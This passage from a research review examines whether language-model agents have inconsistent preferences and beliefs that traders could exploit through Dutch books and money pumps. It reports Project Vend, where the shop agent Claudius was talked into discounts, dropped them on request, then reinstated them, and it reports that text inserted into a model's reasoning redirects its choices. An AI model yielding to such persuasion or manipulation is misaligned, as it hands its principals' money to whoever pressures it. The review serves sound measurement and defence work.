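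In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), agents faced the results of their earlier choices. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose strategy they knew. In each round, a model chose a number from 0 to 10, such as its contribution to a shared fund or its use of a shared resource.

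To explain these choices, the researchers combined two ways of planning with some randomness:

P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full + ω × p_one] + ε/11

Here p_full is the probability of the action if the agent considers all remaining rounds, discounting each by a constant δ, and p_one is its probability if the agent considers only the current round. The agent considers only the current round with probability ω. With probability ε, it picks one of the 11 actions at random. The full version also includes random variation in how the agent compares actions and a tendency to repeat its last action.

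An agent with a constant discount factor δ never has a reason to revise its plan, but an agent that sometimes plans only one step ahead does. Suppose an agent intends to spare a shared resource for five rounds and has a probability ω of 0.2 of ignoring the future in each round. The last round has no future to ignore, so the plan is at risk in four rounds, and the chance that the agent ignores the future at least once is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. It may then break its plan while still wanting the same final result, which is a planning error rather than a change of preference.

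The main results concern how well the formula predicts choices, not the sizes of δ and ω. The formula predicted choices better than a version that assumed perfect planning and almost no randomness. Because that version removes several kinds of imperfection at once, the comparison doesn't establish that the models discounted later rounds or planned only one step ahead.

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 questionnaire-style tasks about sharing money and protecting the environment. The models' answers gave a partner's earnings about as much weight as their own, whereas their choices in the games reflected almost exclusively their own earnings. This gap persisted in the final round of the games, where planning ahead plays no part, so shortsightedness can't explain it.

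These tasks measured social and environmental preferences, and the results may differ for patience. Still, the result weakens the case for using a questionnaire about delayed rewards to predict an agent's behavior. When the researchers gave the models personas with different priorities, estimates from one game generally matched estimates from another game more closely than the questionnaire estimates did. An experiment on patience should therefore probably resemble the work the agent will do.

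### Shifting beliefs and tentative choices

An agent may also break a plan because its beliefs have shifted. Suppose it thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening and plans to take a bet that wins $2 if the event happens and loses $1 if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $1, or $0.80 on average. If the agent later lowers its estimate to 30% without having learned anything, the same bet loses $0.10 on average, so the agent should refuse it. Someone who saw only the agent's decisions could mistake this for a change of preference.

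In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found that models often update their beliefs incorrectly. After seeing new evidence, some models gave probabilities that differed by as much as 30% on average from the correct update of their own earlier estimates. In a betting market, models often bet against their stated beliefs. These problems affected even models that were accurate or well calibrated (events they considered 70% likely happened about 70% of the time).

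When an agent updates incorrectly on new information, that information is harder to rule out as a cause of a change in plan. The agent might overreact to a small piece of relevant news and abandon a plan that it should have kept. Pal and colleagues also found that the models were moderately inconsistent when responding to users who challenged their answers. Asking an agent whether it still wants to follow its plan may therefore change the result.

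More recent evidence suggests mismatches between beliefs and bets are becoming less common. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found far fewer of them in the most capable models. Weaker models sometimes seemed to express the same underlying estimate on different numerical scales in different situations, so their answers could conflict. The study also found that a model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned.

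*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) provides a clear example of a planning error. Models staked an invented currency on yes-or-no predictions, and in three runs, two with a Mistral model and one with Grok, the planned stakes added up to about 0.2% more than the model had available. The models had tracked their wins and losses correctly but made a mistake when adding up their next bets. An agent that makes this mistake would have to change its plan even if its preferences were stable.

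The action a model favors can also change while it is still reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The model had to move through a grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They cut off its written reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately, which showed the move it favored at each point.

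Across 1,276 decisions, the model's favored move changed an average of six times before settling. It typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, often well before the model wrote down its decision. The probability the model gave the move it eventually chose rose from 0.35 at first to 0.92 by the final quarter of its reasoning.

The researchers then checked whether these changes came from correcting a mistake about the grid. For a smaller set of decisions, they repeatedly asked the model six factual questions about its current position. The favored move changed 682 times, but any of the answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a best move to a worse one, it answered all six questions correctly both before and after. In three other cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still tried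 to move into it.

These switches are weak evidence of time-inconsistent preferences. A move the model favors halfway through its reasoning is only a tentative answer. The agent also had no record of any earlier plan, because at each step it saw the grid and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves or reasoning.

The experiment shows that added text can easily redirect a choice. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that its second-favorite move was correct. This always changed the model's favored move when that move's original probability was below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time even when the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the favored move only 9.6% of the time. Old notes or a customer's messages might influence an agent in a similar way, but the researchers tested only text inserted into the model's own reasoning.

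A direct test of time inconsistency should let the agent finish reasoning before its plan is recorded, and allow the same amount of reasoning when it acts. If the agent plans quickly but reasons at length before acting, any difference between the plan and the action may come from the extra reasoning instead of the passage of time.

### A shop that brought back its discounts

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, called Claudius, chose products, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit into the model's input.

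Customers talked Claudius into giving many discounts, according to Anthropic's June 2025 account of the trial. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up about 99% of its customers. Claudius said this was a good point and, after further discussion, announced that it would eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again.

Persuasion seems the most likely explanation. Claudius had adopted the new policy because a customer argued for it, and customers then kept asking for discounts. It may have agreed each time with whoever was talking to it, without ever firmly intending to stop giving discounts. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant such requests.

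Claudius could also have forgotten the policy. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the announcement was in Claudius's notes, or in the model's input, when it offered the next discount. New information is a less convincing explanation, because Anthropic reports no change in the business that made discounts worthwhile. Planning error is also less convincing, because ending discounts was possible and sensible for a shop that was losing money.

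A change in preference is still a possible explanation. A discount pleases the customer immediately, while the lost profit matters later, so a shopkeeper with present bias could make the same resolution and break it the same way. Anthropic could test this by restarting the agent from its saved records, with the policy in view and no customer asking for a discount. If the agent still offered discounts, neither forgetting nor persuasion could explain the reversal.

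In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop and another agent acted as its chief executive. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic changed several things at once, so the cause is uncertain. But if the agents were giving customers money through refunds and credits instead, forgetting the discount policy was probably not the main problem.

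## Direct tests of whether inconsistency can be exploited for money

Claudius gave money away because customers asked for it. A trader could in principle also take money from an agent by offering only trades that match the agent's stated values. Several studies have calculated how much a trader could gain from a language model this way, mostly using the model's answers to separate questions.

An agent with inconsistent beliefs assigns probabilities that contradict each other, and a trader can exploit it with a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the agent loses money whatever happens. An agent with cyclic preferences, like the professor with three contracts, pays for swaps that lead back to where it started. An agent with time-inconsistent preferences pays for a plan and later pays to abandon it. Researchers have mostly calculated sure losses from inconsistent beliefs and have done less work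 on preferences. The studies discussed here include no such calculation for an agent that reverses its plans.

### Betting against stated probabilities

Suppose an agent gives one team a 60% chance of winning a match and the other team 50%, and the match can't end in a draw. The agent should be willing to pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the first team wins, and 50 cents for the same contract on the second team. A trader who sells the agent both contracts collects $1.10 and pays out $1, so the agent loses 10 cents whichever team wins.

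*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses the same two probabilities to introduce a test of language models. The test asks a model for the probabilities of related future events, either in separate chats or all in one chat. Separate chats are harder because the model can't check one answer against another.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models 365,100 questions, about 95% of which went to GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. In the main test, each prompt listed an unnamed stock's last 60 daily returns, and the model gave the probability, to four decimal places, that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. The ranges came from four bins, divided at zero and at one standard deviation on either side, which combine into 14 events, such as a return below zero. Each question had its own session.

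A trader stakes an amount b(i) on each event i at the model's stated probability p(i), with a negative stake for a bet against the event. If the return lands in bin j, the trader's profit is:

Σ b(i) × (M(i, j) − p(i))

Here M(i, j) is 1 if event i includes bin j and 0 otherwise. Andrews and Sarkar choose the stakes with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. They maximize the trader's lowest profit across the four bins, with total stakes of at most $1.

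In one unusually inconsistent case, a model put the chance of a stock's return falling in the bin just below zero at 40%, in the bin just above zero at 38.33%, and in either of the two at 81.67%. The first two figures add up to only 78.33%. The trader buys a third of a contract on each single bin, for 26.11 cents together, and sells a third of a contract on the combined range for 27.22 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 1.11 cents.

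The sure profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being consistent. Raising the first two by 1.11 percentage points and lowering the third by the same amount would make them consistent, and no smaller adjustment would.

Of the 15 models, GPT-OSS-120B gave a trader the lowest average profit, about 0.2 cents per dollar staked. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the highest, 19.9 cents, which is roughly what a trader could gain from a model that assigned a 90% probability to an event and 50% to its opposite. The others, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between. The models differed much less in accuracy, with mean squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

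Chance explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. However, it could lose only a small amount. If trading cost one cent per dollar staked, a trader could have profited on at most six of the 100 combinations of stock and date. Adding questions about how two stocks would move together raised the guaranteed profit by another 0.24 cents. More questions can never reduce the best available profit, since the trader can ignore the extra answers.

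Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt cut the profit almost to zero. A trader would therefore want to ask the questions in separate sessions, and a company could protect its agent by making it consider related bets together.

### Betting on a change of mind

A Dutch book can also exploit how an agent updates its beliefs. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average prediction it expects to make after seeing new data. Suppose an agent gives an event a 60% chance today and expects a report tomorrow that is equally likely to be good or bad. It will change its estimate to 80% if the report is good and 20% if it is bad. These estimates average 50%, so the agent isn't coherent.

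A trader can exploit the difference with three trades, each at a price the agent considers fair:

1. Today, the trader sells the agent a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, for 60 cents.
2. The trader also pays the agent 30 cents for a promise of 60 cents if the report is good.
3. After the report, the trader buys back the first contract for 80 cents or 20 cents.

If the report is good, the trader receives 60 + 60 cents and pays 30 + 80 cents. If it is bad, the trader receives 60 cents and pays 30 + 20 cents. The profit is 10 cents either way.

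Reason and colleagues prove that an agent can be made to lose at most D/(1 + D) of its starting wealth for certain to a trader, where D measures the distance between the current prediction and the average future one. In this example D is 0.1, so the limit is about 9%.

The scheme resembles the one for present bias in that the agent buys something and later sells it back at a different price. But here the agent learns something new between the two trades and responds to it incorrectly. Reason and colleagues studied predictive models in general, so their results don't establish how much a language model would lose. The updating errors that Pal and colleagues found make language models plausible targets. A trader could also test the scheme before placing the first bet by giving another copy of the model each possible report.

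### Removing cycles from a model's preferences

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, consider both kinds of exploitation a serious safety concern for models that act as agents, for instance in automated negotiation. They propose a "rationality layer" that corrects the model's output by sampling its answers to derive consistent probabilities and treating conflicting preferences like votes in an election. They are partly responding to the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argues that language models can't be consistent in these ways because of their architecture.

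To remove a cycle, the layer starts from the option that wins most often in each pair. It then uses maximum cut to divide the options into two groups so that as many of the pairwise results as possible run from one group to the other. Repeating this within each group produces a ranking. Any ranking of the professor's three contracts must contradict at least one of the three preferences. If the layer ranks them A, B, C, the agent refuses to pay to swap A for C, so the dean can't start the cycle.

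*Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach, either scoring each option by its pairwise results or grouping options using the graph of preferences between them. If options in the same cycle count as equally good, the agent has no reason to pay to swap one for another.

None of these repairs would stop an agent from reversing its plan. The agent with β = 0.7 ranks the options one way in week zero and the opposite way in week ten. Neither ranking contains a cycle, so a layer that checks each ranking separately changes nothing, and the trader still collects both fees. Preventing the loss would require software that stores the first ranking and enforces it in week ten, which amounts to resolute choice.

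*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers an explanation for the cycles. Models learn from authors and human raters with incompatible values, so a model may combine several perspectives that are each consistent. Suppose it draws equally often on three perspectives, with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three.

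If the fee were too small to affect its answer, such a model would also accept each swap in the opposite direction a third of the time. A dean who doesn't mind which contract the professor holds could collect a fee for every swap in either direction. An agent that answered completely at random would lose money the same way, so collecting fees from a model isn't enough to show that its preferences are cyclic.

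### Choices from a budget

Economists also test preferences by observing what someone buys as prices change. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a consumer who chooses bundle X when bundle Y is affordable must never choose Y when X would cost strictly less. The same rule applies when a chain of such choices leads from X to Y. Purchases satisfy GARP if and only if a single utility function can explain them.

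*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives a small example of inconsistent choices. In week one, two goods cost $1 and $2, and a consumer buys one of the first and two of the second for $5. In week two, the prices swap and the consumer buys two of the first and one of the second, again for $5. Each week, the other week's bundle would have cost $4. The week-one choice implies that the consumer likes the first bundle at least as much as the second, yet in week two the consumer pays $1 more for the second.

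The critical cost efficiency index measures the size of a violation by how much the budgets would have to shrink for the contradiction to disappear. The index is 0.8 here, compared with 1 for a consistent consumer.

A money pump index measures the inconsistency as an amount of money. Suppose a trader who owns the first bundle sells it to the consumer for $5 in week one and buys the second for $4. In week two, he sells the second for $5 and buys back the first for $4. He ends with the goods he started with and $2 more. Because he charges market prices, the consumer pays no more than it would in a shop, but it could have saved $2 by buying the same bundles in the opposite order.

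Earlier versions of this index use the average or largest gain over possible cycles of trades, while Lanier and colleagues use the total gain from the whole record. Their total can be positive even when the purchases satisfy GARP. For example, someone with $4 in week one and $1 in week two might buy two units of a good at $2 each in the first week and one unit at $1 in the second. Buying one unit in the first week and two in the second would have saved $1, but the purchases satisfy GARP because the buyer couldn't afford two units in week two. A positive total is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than a GARP violation.

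In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that the model's average cost efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, better than people in comparable experiments. He points out that the tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets, so a test with more of both might find more violations. A model could also score 1 by always spending half its budget on each good.

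The result on time doesn't rule out present bias. Suppose the agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 divides a budget between money this week and money next week, and its satisfaction from each amount is the logarithm of that amount. It spends 1/1.7, or 59%, of the budget on this week's money, whatever the prices. A single utility function explains these choices, so the agent scores 1. If it plans ahead for weeks ten and eleven, it spends 50% on each and again scores 1. When week ten arrives, it spends 59% on that week. A GARP test could detect this reversal only if it combined the plans with the later choices.

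### Two values for the same hotel room

An agent can also lose money if the value it puts on an item depends on how the question is asked. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford and colleagues described a person's preferences to six models and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Others presented two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. Each model answered every question 15 times in stateless calls.

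Suppose a model estimates that room X is worth $300 to the person and room Y is worth $400. If both rooms start at the same price, it should estimate that Y's price could rise by $100 before X was as good a deal. If its estimate is $160 instead, a booking site could sell the agent room X for $299 and then offer an upgrade to Y for $155. The agent would accept both offers and pay $454 for a room it had valued at $400.

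The site can also profit if the model's answer is too low. If the answer is that Y could cost only $40 more than X, the site sells the agent room Y for $399 and then offers $45 back for moving to X. The agent accepts because $45 is more than $40, and ends up paying $354 for X, which it had valued at $300. In both cases, the person the agent works for bears the loss.

Ford and colleagues looked for the dollar values that best fit all of a model's average answers. The table shows the typical error that remained, in dollars, along with results from 48 direct comparisons between the two kinds of question:

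| Model | Error, flights | Error, hotels | Comparisons that disagreed | Preferred offer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 | $109 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 | $104 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 | $106 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 | $128 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 | $198 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 | $247 | 20 | 1 |

A comparison counts as a disagreement only if the difference exceeds its 95% margin of error. Chance alone would produce about two or three disagreements in 48 comparisons. Qwen had the fewest disagreements but the largest hotel error, perhaps because its answers varied more, which made differences harder to detect. The hotel errors were 19% to 45% of the listed prices, compared with 2% to 5% for flights, so a trader would profit much more from hotel rooms.

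As with choosing one gamble and pricing another higher, these losses don't require any change of preference over time.

### Training models to resist a trader

Andrews proposes using measures of inconsistency as training penalties. A company would generate artificial choices, check the model's answers against each other and penalize contradictions, without needing correct answers or human ratings. He describes three penalties:

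- **Beliefs:** the largest sure profit from betting against the model's stated probabilities.
- **Budget choices:** one minus the cost efficiency index. Andrews notes that money pump indices can jump after a tiny change in a model's choices, which makes them less convenient for training.
- **Choices under uncertainty:** a measure of whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can together explain how the model divides money among contracts that pay out in different circumstances.

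Andrews stresses that a model that incurs no penalties could still have terrible goals. It could also reverse its plans, because none of the three penalties compares a plan with a later choice. For example, the agent that spends 59% of its budget on the current week incurs no budget penalty.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tried a related method on small models, training Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer factual questions while reducing the profit a trader could make from its probabilities. The trader could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. The median sure profit from negations fell from about 24 cents per dollar staked to 0.3 cents. But half of the training runs failed, in some cases because the model gave every statement a 50% chance, which is consistent but doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

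Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities mostly fixed this. Eight of ten runs met the stability standard, and the models answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, versus 83.2% after ordinary training. The average profit from using two question formats was 4 cents, down from 12 cents with ordinary training. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the method again eliminated the profit from negations, but one of four runs collapsed and the experiment missed several preset targets.

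A low sure profit can also hide unfounded confidence. Before this training, the larger model was nearly certain about most statements, including ones about invented things. Dragonevskiy concludes that some of its apparent consistency came from this overconfidence.

### From calculated losses to real ones

These calculations show that a trader could profit if a model traded at its stated values. Andrews and Sarkar note that nobody can trade on the forecasts they collected, so the reported profits measure inconsistency rather than financial returns. Ford and colleagues offered no trades, and their models had no memory of earlier answers. Dragonevskiy's trader bet directly against the model's probabilities, and the model had no way to refuse. None of the three studies shows a live agent with memory accepting a whole series of losing trades or measures how much such an agent would lose.

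An agent that can refuse trades is harder to exploit. A Dutch book assumes that an agent will both buy and sell at its stated probability, although it expects to gain nothing from either trade. A cautious agent could buy only somewhat below that price and sell only somewhat above it. If the margin on each side is at least as large as the sure profit per dollar staked, the trader can no longer guarantee a gain. A margin of 1.2 cents would protect the model in the stock example, while Mistral Small 3.2 would need about 20 cents in an average case.

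An agent may also act on different beliefs from the ones it states, as models often did in Pal and colleagues' betting market. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) asked models for probabilities and decisions in separate context windows, and Andrews reports that the stated probabilities did not fully explain the decisions. A trader who relied on a model's stated probabilities could therefore lose money.

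The result with all 14 events in one prompt suggests that memory could protect an agent. But in that test the model saw all the questions before it answered any. An agent that receives offers one at a time could have a complete record of its trades and still not know what the trader will offer next.

Claudius is still the live agent with the clearest losses, and its customers didn't need a money pump to cause them. For now, asking an agent for a discount may be an easier way to take its money than carefully planning a series of trades.

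A direct test for time-inconsistent preferences could offer one group of agents the two $1 swaps from the present-bias example. Each agent would have an account, a record of its trades and a clear option to refuse. A second group would start with the $110 due in week eleven and could pay $1 in week zero to swap it for the $100 due in week ten. An agent with β = 0.7 would refuse, because in week zero it still prefers the $110. If the second group paid as readily as the first, the losses would come from a habit of accepting offers rather than from present bias.

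## Evidence from answer probabilities, wording changes and model internals

If only an agent's trades are visible, a habit of accepting offers can look like present bias. So can a habit of picking the first option or answering as a person in a psychology experiment would. To test whether a pattern comes from the model or the question, researchers have examined the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, reworded the questions, and altered the model's internal state while it was choosing.

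### Reading a preference from probabilities

Before a model answers "A" or "B", it computes a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment it could write next. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of the two labels and τ (tau) is the temperature, the odds of A over B are:

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u(A) − u(B)) / τ)

At temperature 1, the model answers A 73% of the time when A's score is 1 higher than the other option's, and 52.5% of the time when it is 0.1 higher.

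Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists have long used the same formula for people. In a random-utility model, a person adds a random amount to the value of each option and picks the highest total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula gives the exact choice probabilities. The logits then correspond to utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the random amounts.

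An economist has to estimate a person's utilities from many choices, but with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, a researcher can read the score for each possible answer after running the question once. This would help in a test for present bias, because a shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% flips the model's choice at temperature 0 but changes the log-odds by only 0.08.

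The formula fits any set of scores, including scores that depend only on which option comes first. Calling the scores utilities makes sense only if they remain stable when irrelevant details change. Buchanan and Foster tested whether they do in 12 models that answered without reasoning. Each question offered two investment portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary.

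All 12 models favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. Preference cycles were rare. When they preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, 11 models also preferred A to C at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time.

The models did much worse when both labels described the same portfolio. Each label should then get half the probability. Llama 3.1 8B came fairly close, with an average split of about 58 to 42, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave almost all the probability to one label.

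In Buchanan and Foster's data, this position bias decided some choices between different portfolios as well as between identical ones, where they note it does no harm. They gave seven open-weight models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better in both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% of pairs designed to be about equally attractive. Position had an even larger effect when four of the small models reasoned before answering.

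In a test for present bias, researchers can correct for the effect of option order by asking the question in both orders and averaging the log-odds. Suppose a model waits 90% of the time when waiting is listed first and 40% of the time when it is listed second. The log-odds of waiting are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average is 0.90, which corresponds to a 71% chance of waiting.

Every model violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding a third option worse than both others should not change the odds between them. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 1.2, to 0.12 for Gemma 4, a factor of about 15. A website could therefore change a model's choice between two closely matched payment plans by listing a third that is worse than both.

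However, the index gives lower scores to models that give more extreme probabilities. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but increasingly extreme probabilities, and the index fell from 0.95 to 0.50. Gemma 4 also scored far worse than Llama 3.1 8B when the two labels described the same portfolio, yet its choice depended on position in only 4% of trade-offs, compared with 14% for Llama. Counting changed choices is more useful than either index for predicting reversals.

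### Changing the wording

Buchanan and Foster summarized each model's attitude to risk with one number, r. In their formula, a portfolio with an expected return of m percent and a standard deviation of s percent is worth m − r × (m² + s²). They then repeated the questions in two other wordings, one of them a compact list.

For Ministral 3 8B, r was 0.0114 in the original wording and 0.0043 in the other two. Suppose a cautious portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. With the higher r, the cautious portfolio is worth 3.6 and the risky one −1.4. With the lower r, they are worth 4.5 and 5.7, so the model's preference between the same two portfolios reverses. Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly all its risk aversion with the compact list. Gemma 4's r stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings, so its attitude to risk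 looks much more like a property of the model.

Training can also give a model a chosen preference. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward an r of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on new questions. The trained model split its probability almost evenly between identical portfolios, so position bias is avoidable in such models.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* proposes a measure called manipulability, which is based on how much a model's average discount factor differs between sessions where it is told to be future-oriented and sessions where it is told to be present-oriented. The available answers allowed a difference of at most 0.33. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to this, but the other ten models did not. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented than when told to be present-oriented.

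A high score means that a model's patience follows instructions, but a low score doesn't establish a firm preference. The model may instead have repeated one answer regardless of the prompt, as Grok-3 did, or answered erratically, as GPT-4o did. Adding some offers that any agent should accept, however patient, would help separate these cases.

The two models with high scores both favored later payments when playing a finance minister and earlier ones when playing someone living through a national disaster. The disaster prompt said that the future was very uncertain, which is a good reason to take money early, so it may have changed the models' beliefs rather than their patience. Telling a model that it lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference.

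Goli and Singh found that GPT models were more patient when questioned in languages such as German and Mandarin, which often use the present tense for future events. Other researchers have reported the same pattern among speakers of these languages, so the models may have learned it from those speakers' writing.

The order of the options can outweigh all of this. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices between $20,000 soon and $100,000 in ten years depended heavily on which option came first. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 also answered by position when the prompt named a deadline, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that without a deadline, its choices were stable when the order changed. One check for position bias therefore can't rule it out for every kind of question. Estimates of present bias should allow for a tendency to choose by position, just as Abels and colleagues allowed for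 a tendency to repeat the last action.

### Finding the layers that drive the choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also examined the internals of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which processes text through 36 layers in sequence. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier words, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. The numbers these components produce are called activations.

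To find the components that affect a choice, the researchers used activation patching:

1. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different answers, such as investment choices with different deadlines, and saved the activations.
2. They ran one of the prompts again, but replaced the activations of one component with those saved from the other prompt.
3. They measured how far the odds of the two answers moved toward those of the other prompt, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete switch.

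The researchers did this with 71 pairs of prompts. Replacing everything that one layer passed to the next had little effect before layer 19, but by layer 24 it switched the answer almost completely. Attention in layer 24 had the largest effect of any single component. Corrupting it moved the odds about 56% of the way to the other answer, but restoring it alone in a corrupted run moved them back much less, so several components probably carry the same information.

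These layers may be involved more in processing a stated time horizon than in patience. Both prompts stated a time horizon in 57 of the 71 pairs, and neither did in ten. In those ten pairs, attention in layers 21 and 22 accounted for most of the effect, and the MLPs contributed little.

Attention in layer 24 was also important when the model classified goals as short-term (cooking dinner) or long-term (becoming a top chef). That task involves no preference, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that the shared layers may simply produce the final answer in both tasks.

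### What happens just before the answer

A chat model's input contains markers that close the user's turn and open the model's own. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the model's choice between an early and a late payment formed across this short stretch of text. Before it, the activations clustered in order of time horizon, from seconds to centuries. At the marker that closes the user's turn, activations for prompts that led to the early payment still overlapped heavily with those for prompts that led to the late one. By the end of the stretch, they had separated into two groups, so the choice could be read from the activations before the model wrote anything.

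The prompts asked for the choice first and the reasons afterward, so the model's written reasons could not have caused the choice. In one example, the model had to pick the option with the greatest benefit over eight months. It chose $500,000 in ten years and then started to justify that choice.

A model's answer can also contradict the reasoning that comes before it. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-8B wrote an argument for indifference between $20 and $30 and then chose the $30. For an agent, the answer matters more than the reasoning because it determines which trade goes through.

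### Steering the model toward the long term

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change the model's time preference directly. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell short-term options from long-term ones. One pair of options contrasted "firefighting and troubleshooting" with "culture-building and capability development". The probe was 99.2% accurate at layer 26, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

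The probe also gives a direction in which activations become more "long-term". The researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations as it ran. At layer 22, the strongest setting they report as successful raised the score for long-term answers from 0.17 to 1.39. The score is a difference in log-probability, so the odds of a long-term answer rose by a factor of exp(1.22), or about 3.4. This is equivalent to raising the probability of a long-term answer from 54% to 80%.

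Steering the other way made open-ended answers focus on immediate problems. A slightly stronger setting made the text worse. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, below the layer where the probe was most accurate.

Steering changes the model's answers, so it is better evidence than the probe that the model uses this information. But its effect is modest compared with that of option order in some models. Changing the order moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 17% to 94%, which multiplies the odds by about 75. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also warn that their steering direction may capture features that accompany long-term options. For example, "culture-building" sounds more strategic than "firefighting", so steering may have moved the model toward strategic language instead of patience.

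The experiment contrasted short-term with long-term options, which doesn't isolate present bias. To isolate it, a researcher could save activations from a choice between rewards today and next week, then patch them into a choice between rewards in week ten and week eleven. If one component gives extra weight to immediate rewards, patching its activations should make the model less likely to choose the week-eleven reward. Patching in the opposite direction should remove the bias from the choice between today and next week.

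### Rewards that the model never receives

None of the models that answered the questionnaires received the $100 or had to wait a week for it, so a critic can reasonably doubt that their answers express impatience.

The best reply is that an agent can make the same choices with someone else's money. If it pays for a plan and then pays to abandon it, the user loses both fees, whether or not the agent wanted anything. This reply works only if the questionnaire answers carry over to real tasks, which is worth checking because Abels and colleagues found a gap between questionnaires and games.

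A researcher could test whether reversals depend on the lack of a real reward by offering an agent something it needs. Suppose an agent writing a long report has a limited number of web searches. It can have five extra searches at stage ten or six at stage eleven, and they are equally useful at either stage. It states its choice at stage one and chooses again at stage ten. A second group of agents gets the same offers in points that have no use. If only the group with points reverses its choices, the questionnaires probably exaggerate the problem for working agents. If both groups reverse equally often, the lack of a real reward does not explain the reversals.

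### Reciting experiments and imitating people

Models' training data includes descriptions of the classic experiments, and at least one model identified a question about delayed payments as a standard test. If a model is only reproducing the published result, it should behave differently when the question is unfamiliar, but a model imitating a typical person could still show the same bias, as long as the prompt suggests that a person is choosing.

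Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, used invented currencies to study imitation in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They told the models that Tenits and Tanas had equal value but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

When the sure payment equalled the risky option's expected value of 10 units, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it in the currency that people preferred but not in the other. When the sure payment was only five units, half the expected value, 17% still made the same choices.

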